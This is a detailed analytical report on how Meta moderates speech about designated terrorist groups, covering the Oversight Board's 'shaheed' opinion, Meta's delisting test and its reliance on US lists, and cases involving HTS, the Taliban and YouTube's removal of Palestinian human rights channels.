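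The treaty binds states, not companies, but Meta promised in 2021 to respect the UN's principles on business and human rights, and the Board uses the test to interpret that promise. The Board accepts that a company may sometimes be stricter than a state. The UN's expert on free expression has argued that states should restrict speech on counterterrorism grounds only when the speaker intends to incite imminent violence and is likely to succeed. Very few posts containing "shaheed" would meet that standard, and if the Board had held Meta to it, most of the DOI policy would have failed along with the ban.

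On legality, the Board found that users could not have learned the rule from what Meta published. Their only clue had been the McVeigh sentence, which Meta deleted in December 2023 when it replaced the ban on "praise" with bans on "glorification" and unclear references. Moderators continued to remove the word, so for a time Meta's public policy omitted a rule that Meta believed to be its most heavily used restriction on any single word. Meta also gave no examples of unclear references.

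The Board readily accepted that Meta had a legitimate aim in preventing violence, so the dispute was about whether a special rule for the word "shaheed" was necessary. Meta already banned glorifying designated people, supporting them and inciting violence, so even without the special rule it could remove a post that used "shaheed" to celebrate a massacre. The rule only added the removal of posts that did none of those things. The Board concluded that the rule was certain to harm free expression and that its benefit was speculative.

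Meta had offered little evidence that banning the use of "shaheed" for designated people had a benefit. Its request cites three court cases that connected the word with terrorist offences. A man convicted of plotting an attack in Copenhagen had told a relative that he wanted to die as a shaheed, and a Texas resident who pleaded guilty to supporting Islamic State had written much the same in Facebook messages. Both men were talking about themselves, so the ban would not have covered what they said. In the third case, an Israeli court convicted the poet Dareen Tatour of online incitement over a poem that contained the line "And follow the caravan of martyrs". Tatour denied that it was a call for violence. These cases show that people who want to commit attacks sometimes use the word, but they don't show that its use by others moves anyone to violence.

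### A road, a press release and 12,000 posts

The Board showed the harm of Meta's rule with examples of posts it would remove. In one, a government announces the death of a designated person and uses the customary honorific, "shaheed". In another, a human rights campaigner describes how a state executed a designated man without trial, calls him "shaheed" and condemns the government's counterterrorism policy.

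The plainest example is a resident who complains about the state of a local street named after a designated person, where the street's name includes "shaheed". The resident didn't choose the name and isn't talking about the man, but must either misname the street or lose the post. Meta had already admitted that it removed the words of reporters who referred to a place or institution by a similar name.

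Harmless posts of this kind break Meta's rule as written, so even accurate moderation would remove them. The Board also described posts that are removed by mistake. For example, someone mourning a relative killed in a terrorist attack might call the victim "shaheed" and condemn the attackers by name. The post breaks no rule, because the word refers to the victim, but a moderator or program that has learnt to look for "shaheed" alongside a designated person's name may well remove it.

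The Board had almost finished its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. It delayed publication to see whether the attack and the war in Gaza had changed how people used the word. Researchers working for the Board reviewed more than 12,000 public posts and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no designated group or person.

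This result has less bearing on the ban than it seems to, because the study covered only public posts that Meta had left up. Throughout this period, Meta was removing posts that called Hamas's dead shaheed, so the sample was missing many posts that might have shown support for Hamas. The ban allowed nearly all the remaining posts because they did not refer to anyone designated. The study is good evidence of what the word ordinarily means during a war, and so of how much innocent speech a careless moderator might remove, but it doesn't show what people would post about designated people if Meta let them.

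The Board knew about this limit and asked Meta, which could see the removed posts. Meta replied that it had found no change in how people used or understood the word during the crisis, but it gave no figures that would let anyone check.

The Board was also concerned that the policy burdened some speakers more than others. An English speaker can easily discuss a dead militant without calling him a martyr, but an Arabic or Urdu speaker may have no other polite way to refer to him, particularly where his organisation holds power and disrespect is dangerous. Many of the 101 public comments on the case made this point about discrimination. One comment, *Comment on Meta's Approach to the Term "Shaheed"* (Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, 2023), argued that treating the word as praise undermines freedom of expression. The commenters were not very representative of the people affected, since 72 of the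 101 submissions came from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa.

### One complaint under three rules

The Board recommended Meta's third option with two changes. It cut the list of signals to three, and it told Meta to apply the usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation even when a signal was present. For example, suppose the Northern Front, the imaginary listed group from earlier, once had a commander called Karim, and his home town has named a road after him. A resident writes, "Shaheed Karim Road has been full of potholes since the winter."

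Under the old rule, Meta removes the complaint and gives the resident a severe strike. Under the second option, a moderator must first find a recognised context for the complaint, which isn't news, academic debate or condemnation. Meta's full list also includes "factual statements", so the post would stay up if the moderator thought of that category. Under the Board's rule, the post stays up without anyone having to find a category, because it contains no weapon, threat, designated attack or other violation.

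Now suppose the resident adds a photograph of the road that shows a mural of Karim holding a rifle. The second option would require removal whatever the context, because the rifle is a signal of violence. Under the Board's rule, the moderator would also have to check whether the resident is discussing Karim neutrally before removing the post. The moderator should find that the resident is, but has to notice that the post is about potholes. The Board accepted this extra difficulty because news reports about dead militants so often show them armed.

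A tribute is much harder to judge, and people disagree most over this kind of post. If someone writes "Shaheed Karim, we miss you", the old rule and the second option both require removal. Meta's request describes an almost identical case, a post that commemorates a designated person with no other praise and no clear purpose. The third option, as Meta first wrote it, would leave the tribute up. Under the Board's version, the outcome is unclear because the Board left in place Meta's newer ban on unclear references, which covers positive remarks that don't glorify violence. A moderator may no longer count "shaheed" against the post but could still object to "we miss you".

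The Board also declined to extend its conclusion to "martyr" in English or to translations in other languages. It thought "martyr" has a more settled meaning, and left Meta to decide which words amount to glorification. But it said the exceptions should apply to those words too, so a newspaper that calls a designated person a martyr in a neutral report should be safe from removal.

### The Board members and critics who wanted to keep the ban

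A minority of the Board disagreed, for different reasons. Some members would have kept the ban because terrorist organisations use "shaheed" to glorify killers, and the prospect of such honour can help to radicalise and recruit people. They admitted that the ban harms free expression. Others stressed that little was known about how much harm the word does or how many innocent posts Meta removes, and preferred to err on the side of safety. A third position was to adopt Meta's second option as a compromise, despite its practical problems.

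It is understandable to favour a ban when evidence is lacking, since a mistake about terrorism can lead to deaths and a mistake about a post usually doesn't. But while researchers may never be able to measure what one word contributes to violence, Meta could have measured its wrongful removals at any time by having Arabic speakers read a random sample of removed posts. If a lack of data always counted in favour of a ban, a company could protect its rules by not examining them.

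*Shaheed* (2024), published two days after the opinion by CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism on social media, makes a more practical objection. The Board had written that Meta's other rules would contain the danger if "enforced accurately". CyberWell replied that Meta did not enforce them accurately, and that this was the wrong time to remove a safeguard. For the Board's consultation in 2023, CyberWell's analysts had examined 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and had been flagged as probably antisemitic. They found that praise of designated people was readily available, although Meta's rules banned it. Shortly before the opinion appeared, they looked again and found tributes to Saleh al-Arouri, a founder of Hamas's military wing, and a group with 3,500 followers that commemorated Hezbollah's dead.

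CyberWell chose posts that already looked antisemitic, so its sample can't show how often people use the word to praise terrorists. It does show that people do so on Facebook, and that Meta missed some clear cases. The ban didn't stop those tributes, which were online while it was in force, and CyberWell agrees that many uses of the word are legitimate. One could take its evidence as a case for better enforcement of the ban on glorification, which CyberWell also asks for.

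Its point about accuracy is still a good one. Moderators misjudged context in many of the Board's own cases, and under its remedy they must judge it more often, whereas a ban on a word is easy to apply. The Board's answer is that Meta may still remove a post that glorifies a designated person, threatens violence or shows a weapon without a legitimate reason, so moderators keep all their powers except removing a post for the word alone. A supporter who knows the new rule can avoid part of it by posting a portrait of the dead man in a suit rather than with a weapon. Such a post may stay up, but it also contains less of what makes propaganda dangerous.

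CyberWell also complained that Meta's list was too short, because it left out attackers who belonged to no group and people such as Ibrahim al-Nabulsi of the Lion's Den, a Palestinian armed group that was not an FTO. CyberWell was wrong to suggest that Meta's policy covers only members of groups that the State Department recognises, since Meta makes its own designations and can designate a lone attacker. But the complaint shows that people who fear terrorism can be as unhappy with a rule built on US lists as people who fear censorship.

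### The groups that wanted more

Digital rights organisations welcomed the opinion but thought it should have gone further. SMEX (2024), based in Beirut, noted that the Board had not repeated its earlier demand for Meta's full list of designated people and groups. SMEX wanted Meta to publish that list and a list of every word it bans. Access Now's *A step in the right direction* makes the same two demands. Marwa Fatafta, who directs Access Now's policy work in the Middle East and North Africa, argued that Meta had added to the stigma against Arabs and Muslims by associating an important religious word with terrorism. EFF called on Meta to carry out the recommendations in full.

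SMEX had asked the Board to tell Meta to stop using automated systems on the word "shaheed" altogether. Other groups would have let software refer posts containing the word to a person but not remove them. The Board replied that much of this was not feasible on platforms of Meta's size, and instead asked for evidence that the software works. Meta had told the Board that it measured accuracy for the DOI policy as a whole and not for each type of violation. The Board pointed out that a system can do well on average and still do badly on posts that contain one particular word.

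None of the Board's seven recommendations questioned Meta's practice of putting everyone on the US lists into Tier 1. The Board recommended changing how Meta treats the word "shaheed" when it refers to someone the US government has listed, and it asked Meta to be more open about the names it adds itself. The recommendations are therefore compatible with almost any view of how much a platform should rely on government lists.

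### Meta's answer

Meta had 60 days to reply and did so in May 2024. It updated its reply on July 2 in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), where PAO stands for policy advisory opinion. The last column of the table draws on the progress reports Meta has published since.

| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer in 2024 | What Meta did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop presuming that "shaheed" breaks the rules; remove it only with a signal of violence or another violation | Undecided in May; accepted in full in July | Changed its internal guidance, but had not finished the public text by March 2026 |
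| 2. Publish examples of unclear references, including one with "shaheed" | Accepted in full | Was still preparing them in March 2026 |
| 3. Put the new rule and its exceptions into the guidance for moderators | Undecided in May; accepted in full in July | Told the Board in October 2024 that it had done so |
| 4. Explain how it designates people and groups, and publish the number in each tier | Accepted in part; refused to publish numbers | Published an explanation in November 2024 |
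| 5. Audit the list regularly and remove names that no longer belong on it | Accepted in full; said that it was finalising an audit process | Published an account of how it considers removals in November 2024 |
| 6. Explain how it measures accuracy, and publish results that people can compare by language or region | Accepted in part; refused to publish results | Treated its written explanation as sufficient |
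| 7. Explain how its software predicts violations and how it sets the threshold for removal | Accepted in full | Updated several public pages in late 2024 |

Meta hesitated over the first recommendation because it had not studied what would stay up if it used only three signals. In what it called a labelling exercise, staff gathered real posts from the countries where the word comes up most often in Meta's moderation and tested the new guidance on them. According to Meta, the initial results indicated that the three signals, together with its other rules, caught the most harmful posts without restricting too much speech, so it accepted the Board's version. Outsiders cannot check this result because Meta did not publish the number of posts, the countries or the error rate. The result is still some evidence for the new guidance, because Meta was testing a proposal more lenient than its own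 and could have used a bad result to reject it.

Meta's reason for refusing to release the numbers in recommendation 4 is weak. It argued that totals would be "data without meaning" unless people could also see the full list, which it refuses to publish. SMEX called this argument unacceptable. Totals would be useful even without the list. The Board had learned that Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022, with criminal groups the largest class, and that it used its process for removing names fewer than ten times that year. These figures alone suggest that Meta was adding names much faster than it was removing them.

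SMEX also objected that Meta had given no timetable for its promises and would not consider removing anyone who was still on a US list. SMEX considered this condition biased against Muslims and Arabic speakers.

In recommendation 6, the Board had asked for the precision of Meta's software (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and its recall (the share of all rule-breaking posts that it finds). High precision would reassure people who fear censorship, and high recall those who share CyberWell's fears. Meta replied that it had begun to measure accuracy for separate types of violation within the DOI policy, which answered one of the Board's criticisms, but that it would not publish the results.

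### What changed, and what users can see

Meta's moderators have worked under the new guidance since about October 2024. In its progress report for the second half of that year, Meta described the rule much as the Board had proposed it. Users may call a designated person who has died shaheed in social and political discourse, which includes news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta removes the word when a post falls outside those contexts and contains one of the three signals.

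Meta expected to add this to its public policy in 2025 but did not. In the appendix to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), dated March 19, 2026, Meta still classed recommendations 1 and 2 as "in progress". It explained that it was preparing several changes to the DOI policy and wanted to publish them together to keep the text readable. It planned to add the links to the public US lists, which it had promised in 2024, in the same update. The main text of Meta's policy in November 2026 does not appear to contain the promised "shaheed" example.

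Both organisations have nevertheless described the change as complete. The Board's annual report lists it among the improvements Meta made in 2024 and early 2025, although the Board had written in its opinion that it would count the first recommendation as implemented only when Meta updated its public rules. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) states that the company "updated its policy", but Meta had updated only the version that moderators read.

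Because of the delay, editors who learned to avoid the word, knowing they could lose their page after a few severe strikes, have no official text confirming that they may now use it. A user whose post a moderator wrongly removes has no published rule to cite in an appeal. An unpublished exception is also easy to lose, as happened with the Facebook guidance that would have protected the post about Abdullah Öcalan.

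The Board's data team produced the only published measurement of the change's effect. The team used the Meta Content Library, a tool that lets approved researchers search public posts, to count posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. The Oversight Board reports that the number of such posts per day was 19.5% higher in October 2024 to April 2025, after the change, than in March to August 2024, before it. The figure is based on 31,498 posts. Meta's page on free expression repeats this result without adding new data.

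The increase may have little to do with the new guidance. The second period included Israel's ground invasion of Lebanon, the killing of Hamas's leader Yahya Sinwar and the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so people would have written about the dead more often under any rule. The team's published account mentions no comparison group, such as Arabic posts containing an ordinary word for "killed" over the same months, which could have shown whether those posts had also increased. The figure also covers every use of "shaheed", although the old rule applied only when the word referred to a designated person. The team counted only posts with more than 50,000 views, which left out the resident with the pothole and almost everyone else the Board had used as an example.

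A count of removals would be far more informative. Meta found that "shaheed" was the largest category of removals under the DOI policy over two months in 2021 and 2022. If it repeated that analysis for two months under the new guidance and published both counts, people could see how many posts the change had kept up. A sample of the posts that now stay up would show how many praise killers, as the minority and CyberWell feared. Meta has published neither the two counts nor such a sample.

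## What happens when a government adds or removes a name?

Meta automatically places a group in Tier 1 when the United States lists it as a terrorist organization, but doesn't automatically remove the group when the United States delists it. Delisting only makes the group eligible for a review, and Meta may still keep it on its internal list for its own reasons. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian movement whose leader became president in January 2025, did not become eligible for review until August 2026.

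### How a group can leave Meta's list

Meta announced its current test for delisting in January 2024, together with the two-tier system. The test applies to every kind of designated group or person, and a change in behaviour is supposed to trigger it. To pass, the party must not be listed by the US government as an FTO, an SDGT or a narcotics kingpin, and must no longer be involved in violence or hate. It also must not be a symbol of violence or hate, or a name that others use to incite violence or spread propaganda. Meta repeated the test in almost the same words in October 2026.

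The first condition gives the US government a veto over a group's removal from Tier 1. Suppose the Northern Front, the imaginary group from earlier, signs a peace agreement, hands in its weapons and wins an election. Even if Meta's own specialists are convinced that it has changed, it stays in Tier 1 under Meta's test as long as the State Department keeps it on either terrorist list. Meta may still remove a grateful remark about its clinics. A group that stops being an FTO but remains an SDGT also stays in Tier 1, because one listing is enough.

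Meta claims the freedom to disagree when Washington removes a group from its terrorist list, but not when Washington adds one. If the State Department delists the Front, Meta can still decide that the group is too violent to allow back. That freedom makes some sense, because governments also delist groups for diplomatic and humanitarian reasons, as the Biden administration did with the Houthis in 2021. A platform that copied every removal would sometimes readmit a movement that was as dangerous as before.

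The third condition can keep a name on the list after the group or person is gone. Goebbels is dead, but neo-Nazis still use his name, so it makes sense that he stays listed. The condition is harder to justify for a movement that has made peace while a breakaway faction keeps fighting under the movement's old flag.

Colombia's largest guerrilla army, the FARC, was such a movement. It signed a peace agreement in 2016, disarmed in 2017 and entered Congress as a political party in 2018. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States took it off the FTO list only on December 1, 2021. On the same day, the State Department listed two groups led by fighters who had rejected the peace or gone back to war. If Meta's present test had existed then, the FARC would have stayed in Tier 1 for five years after making peace, regardless of Meta's own view of the group.

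One of the two new entries, "Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia – People's Army", is also the name the old guerrilla army used. A moderator who checks posts against a list of names would have trouble telling a former rebel's election poster from a dissident's recruitment poster. The State Department did distinguish former rebels from dissidents, though late, and a company without the department's intelligence might have done it badly.

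Delays of this length are common. The Basque separatist group ETA dissolved itself in 2018 but stayed on the FTO list until May 2022. That delay probably had little effect on users, because they had only ETA's past to discuss, but a delay matters much more when the listed group is running a country.

### The Taliban and the girls' schools

The Taliban were listed as an SDGT when they took Kabul in August 2021, and they stayed on the list after taking power. In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on its Facebook page the Taliban spokesman's announcement that schools for women and girls would reopen in March. Meta removed the report as praise of a terrorist group and penalised the administrator who posted it. The Oversight Board found the removal inconsistent with Meta's policy, which permits reporting on terrorist groups.

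The newspaper had appealed, and a second reviewer had made the same mistake. The post then went into a queue for removals that Meta's systems flag as possibly wrong, but fewer than 50 Urdu speakers were working on that queue, and nobody got to the post. Meta restored it only after the Board picked the case.

The report was plainly news, and the kind that people later need to hold a government to its word. When March came, the Taliban kept the girls' secondary schools shut, and an Afghan who wanted to point out the broken promise had to be able to quote it.

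In July 2022 Meta closed the Facebook pages of Afghanistan's state broadcaster and state news agency, explaining that US law sanctions the Taliban as a terrorist organisation. Meta had a better reason to close these pages than to remove a newspaper's report, because hosting a listed group carries legal risk. Still, Afghans lost the pages of a broadcaster that had existed long before the Taliban took it over.

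### Facebook during the fall of Assad

HTS began as the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, which the United States and the UN both listed in May 2014. It broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Revokes Foreign Terrorist Designation for Syria's HTS*. The listings stayed in place, and governments treated HTS as the same organisation under another name. HTS was therefore in Tier 1 when it led the offensive that began on November 27, 2024, and brought down Bashar al-Assad's government in 12 days.

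During those days Meta removed the journalist's video of a speech by an HTS commander, and the photograph of the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with an extract from his speech. Both speeches were calls to battle. The commander told his fighters to "attack your enemies and suffocate them", and al-Sharaa told his not to "waste a single bullet except in the chests of your enemy". But the commander also announced that the revolution had entered a new phase, and the extract from al-Sharaa told fighters to leave the captured cities to the police and mentioned that the rebels had released the regime's prisoners.

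Meta initially removed both posts only for channelling. When the Oversight Board selected the cases, Meta added that the posts also broke its policy on violence and incitement.

The user who had posted the photograph asked the Oversight Board why Meta had allowed pictures and quotations of Assad throughout the war. The US government had condemned Assad's side too, listing Syria as a state sponsor of terrorism since 1979 (Al-Monitor, *US lifts Syria's terror designation after 47 years*, 2026) and putting Assad himself under sanctions. But Meta's rules don't mention the list of state sponsors, and its definition of a terrorist excludes governments. So Assad's supporters could share his speeches more freely than the rebels' supporters could share al-Sharaa's.

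In early December 2024, Meta recognised the emergency in Syria and activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a set of extra measures for wars and similar events. It removed calls for civilians to take up arms and posts that exposed people as associates of the old regime, and it helped fact-checkers find false claims about the fighting. These measures mostly added restrictions, and none relaxed the ban on relaying HTS's statements.

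The ban also affected people who had relayed nothing. The Oversight Board's *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* describes a Facebook thread that began with a post by a user in Macedonia about Assad's flight to Moscow. Somebody commented in Bulgarian that HTS were "Islamists from Al-Qaeda". A third user replied that HTS was one of the groups that had driven Assad out, and linked to its Wikipedia article. Meta removed the reply. The user who wrote it told the Board that they condemned HTS and had shared the link for information.

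Meta restored the comment after the Oversight Board asked about it, and admitted that it contained no positive judgement of HTS. Removing the comment was a plain error, whereas Meta had applied its rules correctly to the two Syrian posts. After the Taliban case, the Board had asked Meta to check how accurately its reviewers applied the exception for news reporting. Meta said it had done so, but the Board noted that Meta had published no evidence of this.

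### A confidential exception for one man

Al-Sharaa became Syria's interim president at the end of January 2025. For almost four weeks, sharing a copy of one of his statements without a caption still counted as terrorist channelling under Meta's rules. On February 25, Meta sent its moderators confidential guidance to allow his speeches, decisions, press releases and interviews, provided that people shared them as statements of the president. On May 20, it extended the guidance to other references to al-Sharaa, including positive ones.

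The exception was narrow. Moderators still had to remove glorification and support of HTS, although many of its former members now held senior posts in the government. Meta confirmed to the Board that it had no similar guidance for any other member of that government. The interior minister, Anas Khattab, was an SDGT until November 2025 (Psaledakis and Heavey, 2025), and so belonged in Tier 1. If a Damascus resident had copied a curfew announcement without comment, Meta could have removed the post if the announcement came from Khattab, but the post could have stayed up if it came from the president.

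Users learned of the guidance only because the Oversight Board mentioned it when announcing the two cases on May 13, 2025. The Board later ruled that a rule that is in force but kept secret fails the requirement that people be able to know what they may say. Meta had described the guidance as temporary and may not have wanted to write one politician into a permanent global policy. A short public notice with an end date would have met that concern.

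The guidance also shows how much freedom Meta has. In February 2025 al-Sharaa was an SDGT and HTS was an FTO, so under Meta's own test neither could leave the list. Meta still let users relay al-Sharaa's words. The US veto determines who stays in Tier 1, but Meta decides how Tier 1 restricts other users' speech, and it can loosen those restrictions for a particular person, country or month without waiting for the US government.

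It might not have done so against Washington's wishes. The wider permission of May 20 came six days after President Trump met al-Sharaa in Riyadh and a week after the Board made the first guidance public. Either event may have prompted it. The February guidance is better evidence of independence because it came before Trump announced any change in US policy.

### Two readings of the same speeches

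The Board divided over whether the two posts should have stayed up despite breaking Meta's rules. Both sides used the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of UN-backed criteria for deciding when speech is likely enough to cause violence to justify restricting it. The criteria include the political context, the speaker's influence and intention, and the likelihood of harm.

The majority first considered what Syrians could find out under a government that controlled the press and arrested people who posted opposition news. It argued that families trying to work out whether the war was about to reach them could use the news that a new offensive had started, that cities had changed hands and that the rebels meant to go on to Damascus. The hashtags on the journalist's video led to more posts about the offensive. SMEX, the Lebanese digital rights group, told the Board that the rebels' updates served the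 rebels' aims but were still vital to people trying to stay informed.

The majority also thought the posts were unlikely to add to the violence. The speeches addressed HTS's fighters, who were already fighting, and did not ask civilians to join them. The two people who shared the speeches had no evident role in the group. The majority reasoned that a moderator shouldn't assume a bystander who shares a video of a commander's speech intends the fighters to kill, even though the commander may well intend it.

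The minority read the speeches as orders to kill, given by influential leaders to highly obedient fighters. HTS had a record of torture and unlawful killing, and its "enemies" might include civilians. The minority thought Syrians could find more objective and more useful reports elsewhere on social media, and shared Meta's fear that uncritical reposts effectively give a listed group an account.

The minority argued that precedent supported its position. The Board had earlier supported removing a statement by Tigray's regional government during Ethiopia's civil war and a video of a captive held by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. Those wars also involved atrocities, censorship and rebel advances. The majority answered that in the Tigray case the threat came from a warring party's official account, and that the Sudanese video exposed a prisoner and had a caption that seemed to endorse the captors.

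That answer is persuasive for Tigray, because a bystander's repost is different from a belligerent's own announcement. But the minority is right that the posts told civilians little. Reading that God had bestowed cities on the rebels would have done little to help someone decide whether to flee Damascus, and the useful facts in the speeches would have fitted into one line of news. However, the minority also assumes that better reports were available, which is doubtful in a country where people could be arrested for posting them.

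Neither side had evidence about what readers did with such posts. Meta could have supplied some, since it holds the removed posts from this war and others. The Board made its three recommendations partly to obtain this evidence.

The Board also noticed a difficulty that it left open. Meta's incitement policy treats a call to shoot the enemy as a threat of serious violence, although the law of armed conflict generally lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers but not civilians. Meta's rules made little use of that distinction. They were more lenient towards threats against HTS than against Assad's army, and the Board pointed out that this held regardless of how either side behaved.

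### Meta's reply

Meta agreed to restore the two posts within seven days, as it must when the Oversight Board overturns a decision. The Board's recommendations are not binding. Meta responded to them on December 2, 2025.

The Board had asked Meta to add an option to its Crisis Policy Protocol. In a war, Meta could suspend the ban on sharing a listed group's information, suspend the strikes against users who break it, or teach users how to share such information within the rules. It would have to announce its choice publicly. Meta promised only to look into whether this was feasible.

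The Board also asked Meta to study how the ban on channelling affects civilians in wartime. It suggested taking six months of removals from several conflicts and comparing the posts that could have caused harm with those that could have kept people informed. Meta declined to do formal research. It said it was already consulting experts about the DOI policy, classed the recommendation as "implemented in part", and said it would provide no further updates. Consultation is a poor substitute for the study because outside experts cannot count what Meta took down in Idlib or Khartoum, though they can describe how people there experience the ban.

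The last request was for Meta to explain how it had tried to fit its policies to the law of armed conflict. Meta referred to its human rights reports and marked the request as complete in its March 2026 progress report. It also said that when it designates armed groups, it considers how far they distinguish between fighters and civilians. Meta can put a rebel army in Tier 2 instead of Tier 1 on that basis, unless the group is on a US list.

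### The long end of the Syrian listings

Governments and the UN removed HTS and its leader from their lists in stages over more than a year. The last column of the table shows how the first condition of Meta's delisting test applies to each decision.

| Date | Decision | Result under Meta's first condition |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2025 | The United States revokes HTS's FTO listing | HTS still cannot leave, because it remains an SDGT |
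| October 21, 2025 | Britain removes HTS from its list of banned groups | No change |
| November 6, 2025 | The UN Security Council removes al-Sharaa | No change |
| November 7, 2025 | The United States removes the SDGT listings of al-Sharaa and Khattab | Meta may consider both men for delisting |
| February 27, 2026 | A UN Security Council committee removes HTS | No change |
| August 24, 2026 | The United States revokes HTS's SDGT listing | Meta may consider HTS for delisting |

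The first step mattered less than it appeared to. In *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay'at Tahrir Al-Sham*, Rubio (2025) cited the group's announced dissolution, the new government's commitment to fight terrorism and Trump's promise to ease sanctions. But a State Department spokesperson told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that HTS was still an SDGT. When the Board published its decision that October, it reported that Meta was evaluating whether HTS met the criteria for removal. HTS would not meet the first of those criteria for another ten months, so Meta could not remove it before then without setting aside its own condition.

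International opinion had shifted by then, and Abdulghany (2026) notes in *Delisting “Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham” and “al-Nusra” from UN Sanctions* that the UN committee's decision to delist HTS was unanimous. For the next six months, HTS was off both the UN and British lists, but Meta's test still ruled out delisting it because one American entry remained.

Even the US government was barely enforcing that entry. Al-Monitor judged that it had little practical effect, because waivers and licences already permitted dealings with the Syrian government. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, one of those licences covered transactions that HTS's role in the government might otherwise have made illegal. An American company could use it to do business with former HTS leaders. Meta's test depends only on whether the name is on the list, regardless of any licences, so a platform that defers to the US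 government can end up stricter than the government itself.

The American decision of August 2026 was also selective. On the same day, the Treasury relisted two men it had earlier sanctioned for ties to HTS. It now accused one of supporting al-Qaeda and the other of acting for Hurras al-Din, an al-Qaeda offshoot in Syria. Both should therefore remain in Tier 1. A government with intelligence services ought to be better than a company at making such distinctions.

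HTS still has to satisfy Meta's other two conditions, and it is not obvious how Meta should apply them. The group says it no longer exists, so in one sense it can't be involved in violence, but its former fighters are now in the security forces. UN investigators reported that some 1,400 people, mostly civilians, were killed on Syria's coast in March 2025, and that members of the new government's forces took part. Meta's published test doesn't specify whether to attribute that violence to HTS or to the state, which Meta's definition of terrorism does not cover. Under the third condition, on symbols, the name could stay on the list for as long as jihadists elsewhere admire the al-Nusra Front.

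Syrians cannot look up HTS's status on Meta's list, because Meta does not publish it. In October 2026, Fares Akkad, Meta's regional director, met Syria's communications minister to discuss restoring advertising and business tools on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to the Syrian state news agency (Alkhalouf, 2026, *Syrie : des discussions avec Meta pour relancer les services commerciaux*). Two days later, he met the information minister in Damascus, and the same agency reported that they discussed countering "misinformation and rumors", among other subjects (Attal, 2026, *Syrian Information Minister, Meta regional director discusses digital media cooperation*). Neither report mentions HTS's status on Meta's list. Syrians who write that HTS saved or ruined the country still have to guess which version of the rules a moderator will apply.

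### What new listings have changed

Platforms can act on an addition within days. The United States listed the IRGC on April 15, 2019, and Instagram closed the accounts of Qassem Soleimani and other commanders the same week.

Platforms' responses to the listings of 2025 and 2026 are much harder to trace. Meta doesn't announce whom it adds to its own list, and for most of these groups there is no public record of removed posts or closed accounts. The account of those groups below is therefore based mainly on what Meta's rules imply.

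Meta's rules imply that a terrorist listing changes very little in how it treats the best-known drug cartels. The State Department listed eight Latin American criminal groups as FTOs on February 20, 2025, six of them Mexican cartels. The Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels were already on the narcotics kingpin list, which was enough to put them in Tier 1, and Meta has long had its own ban on criminal organisations. The new listings increased the legal risk of giving these cartels accounts, but gave Meta no new reason to remove other people's posts about them.

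Besides removing such groups, Meta reports sending messages to people who may be at risk of being recruited by them. It finds these people through their connections to networks it has already taken down. The campaigns cover seven countries, including Mexico, Colombia and Haiti, and reached more than 250,000 people in the latest period. Meta doesn't present the campaigns as a response to the US listings, and the number of people reached is not evidence that anyone stayed out of a gang.

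The far-left listings could matter more, because few moderators would otherwise have had to consider these groups. In November 2025 the State Department moved to list Antifa Ost and three other European groups, all of which belong in Tier 1 under Meta's rules. Trump had signed an order in September calling Antifa in the United States a domestic terrorist organisation, but the order did not add Antifa to any of the three lists named in Meta's rules. American law has no domestic counterpart to the FTO list. When Meta changed its treatment of Antifa in March 2026, it made the same change for QAnon, which the United States had not listed, so the listings alone can't explain the change.

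The State Department listed the Lebanese branch of the Muslim Brotherhood in 2026. The branch had won a seat in parliament in 2022, so Lebanese users now face the same problem with it that they already had with Hezbollah. If Meta applies its rule as written, a constituent who copies the branch's election statement without comment is channelling for a terrorist group. Moderators have an internal exception for elections, but it protects a post only if the post makes its subject clear.

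Britain's ban on Palestine Action determines only what is a crime in Britain, but the American terrorism sanctions of August 2026 bring the group under Meta's global rules. If a user in Canada or India writes favorably about the group's campaign, Meta could remove the post as an unclear reference to the group. It is not publicly known whether Meta has removed any such posts.

### YouTube and three Palestinian organisations

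In early October 2025, YouTube deleted the channels of Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, three organisations that document alleged Israeli abuses. This was the best-documented case from that year, though it did not involve a terrorist listing. The Intercept reported a month later that the deletions had removed more than 700 videos, including an investigation into the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh.

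The State Department had sanctioned the three in September 2025 for helping the International Criminal Court investigate Israelis. It used an executive order about the court, which is separate from the counterterrorism order behind the SDGT list. YouTube confirmed to The Intercept that it had deleted the channels because of the sanctions, and said Google was committed to complying with sanctions and trade laws.

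Removing a sanctioned organisation's channel is easier to defend legally than removing a stranger's praise, because a channel is arguably a service to the sanctioned party. Sarah Leah Whitson, who directs the advocacy group Democracy for the Arab World Now, told The Intercept that she could not see how sharing these organisations' information would violate sanctions. The exemption for informational materials gives her objection some support, since nearly everything on the channels was information. But no court has decided how the exemption applies to a free account, and YouTube chose the interpretation that carried no risk for Google.

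Which government acted also mattered. Israel declared Al-Haq a terrorist organisation in October 2021, but YouTube left its channel up for another four years. YouTube removed it within weeks of an American measure that did not accuse Al-Haq of terrorism.

YouTube bans material produced by violent extremist groups, no matter who uploads it. The sanctions did not trigger this ban because they were not a terrorist listing, so another user who had saved the Abu Akleh investigation should have been free to post it again. Users usually could not repost a video produced by a group on the FTO list.

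## Does removing this speech reduce violence, and what is lost?

Nobody knows whether removing praise of listed groups prevents attacks, because no study appears to have tested it directly. The evidence on two other measures is better. After a platform closes a hateful group's own accounts, the group's followers tend to see less hateful material there. If platforms keep removing a group's propaganda, the group finds it much harder to hold an audience, though some supporters move elsewhere. Almost all of this evidence concerns what people do online. The losses are easier to document and include videos that prosecutors could use against war criminals.

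### Closing a group's own accounts

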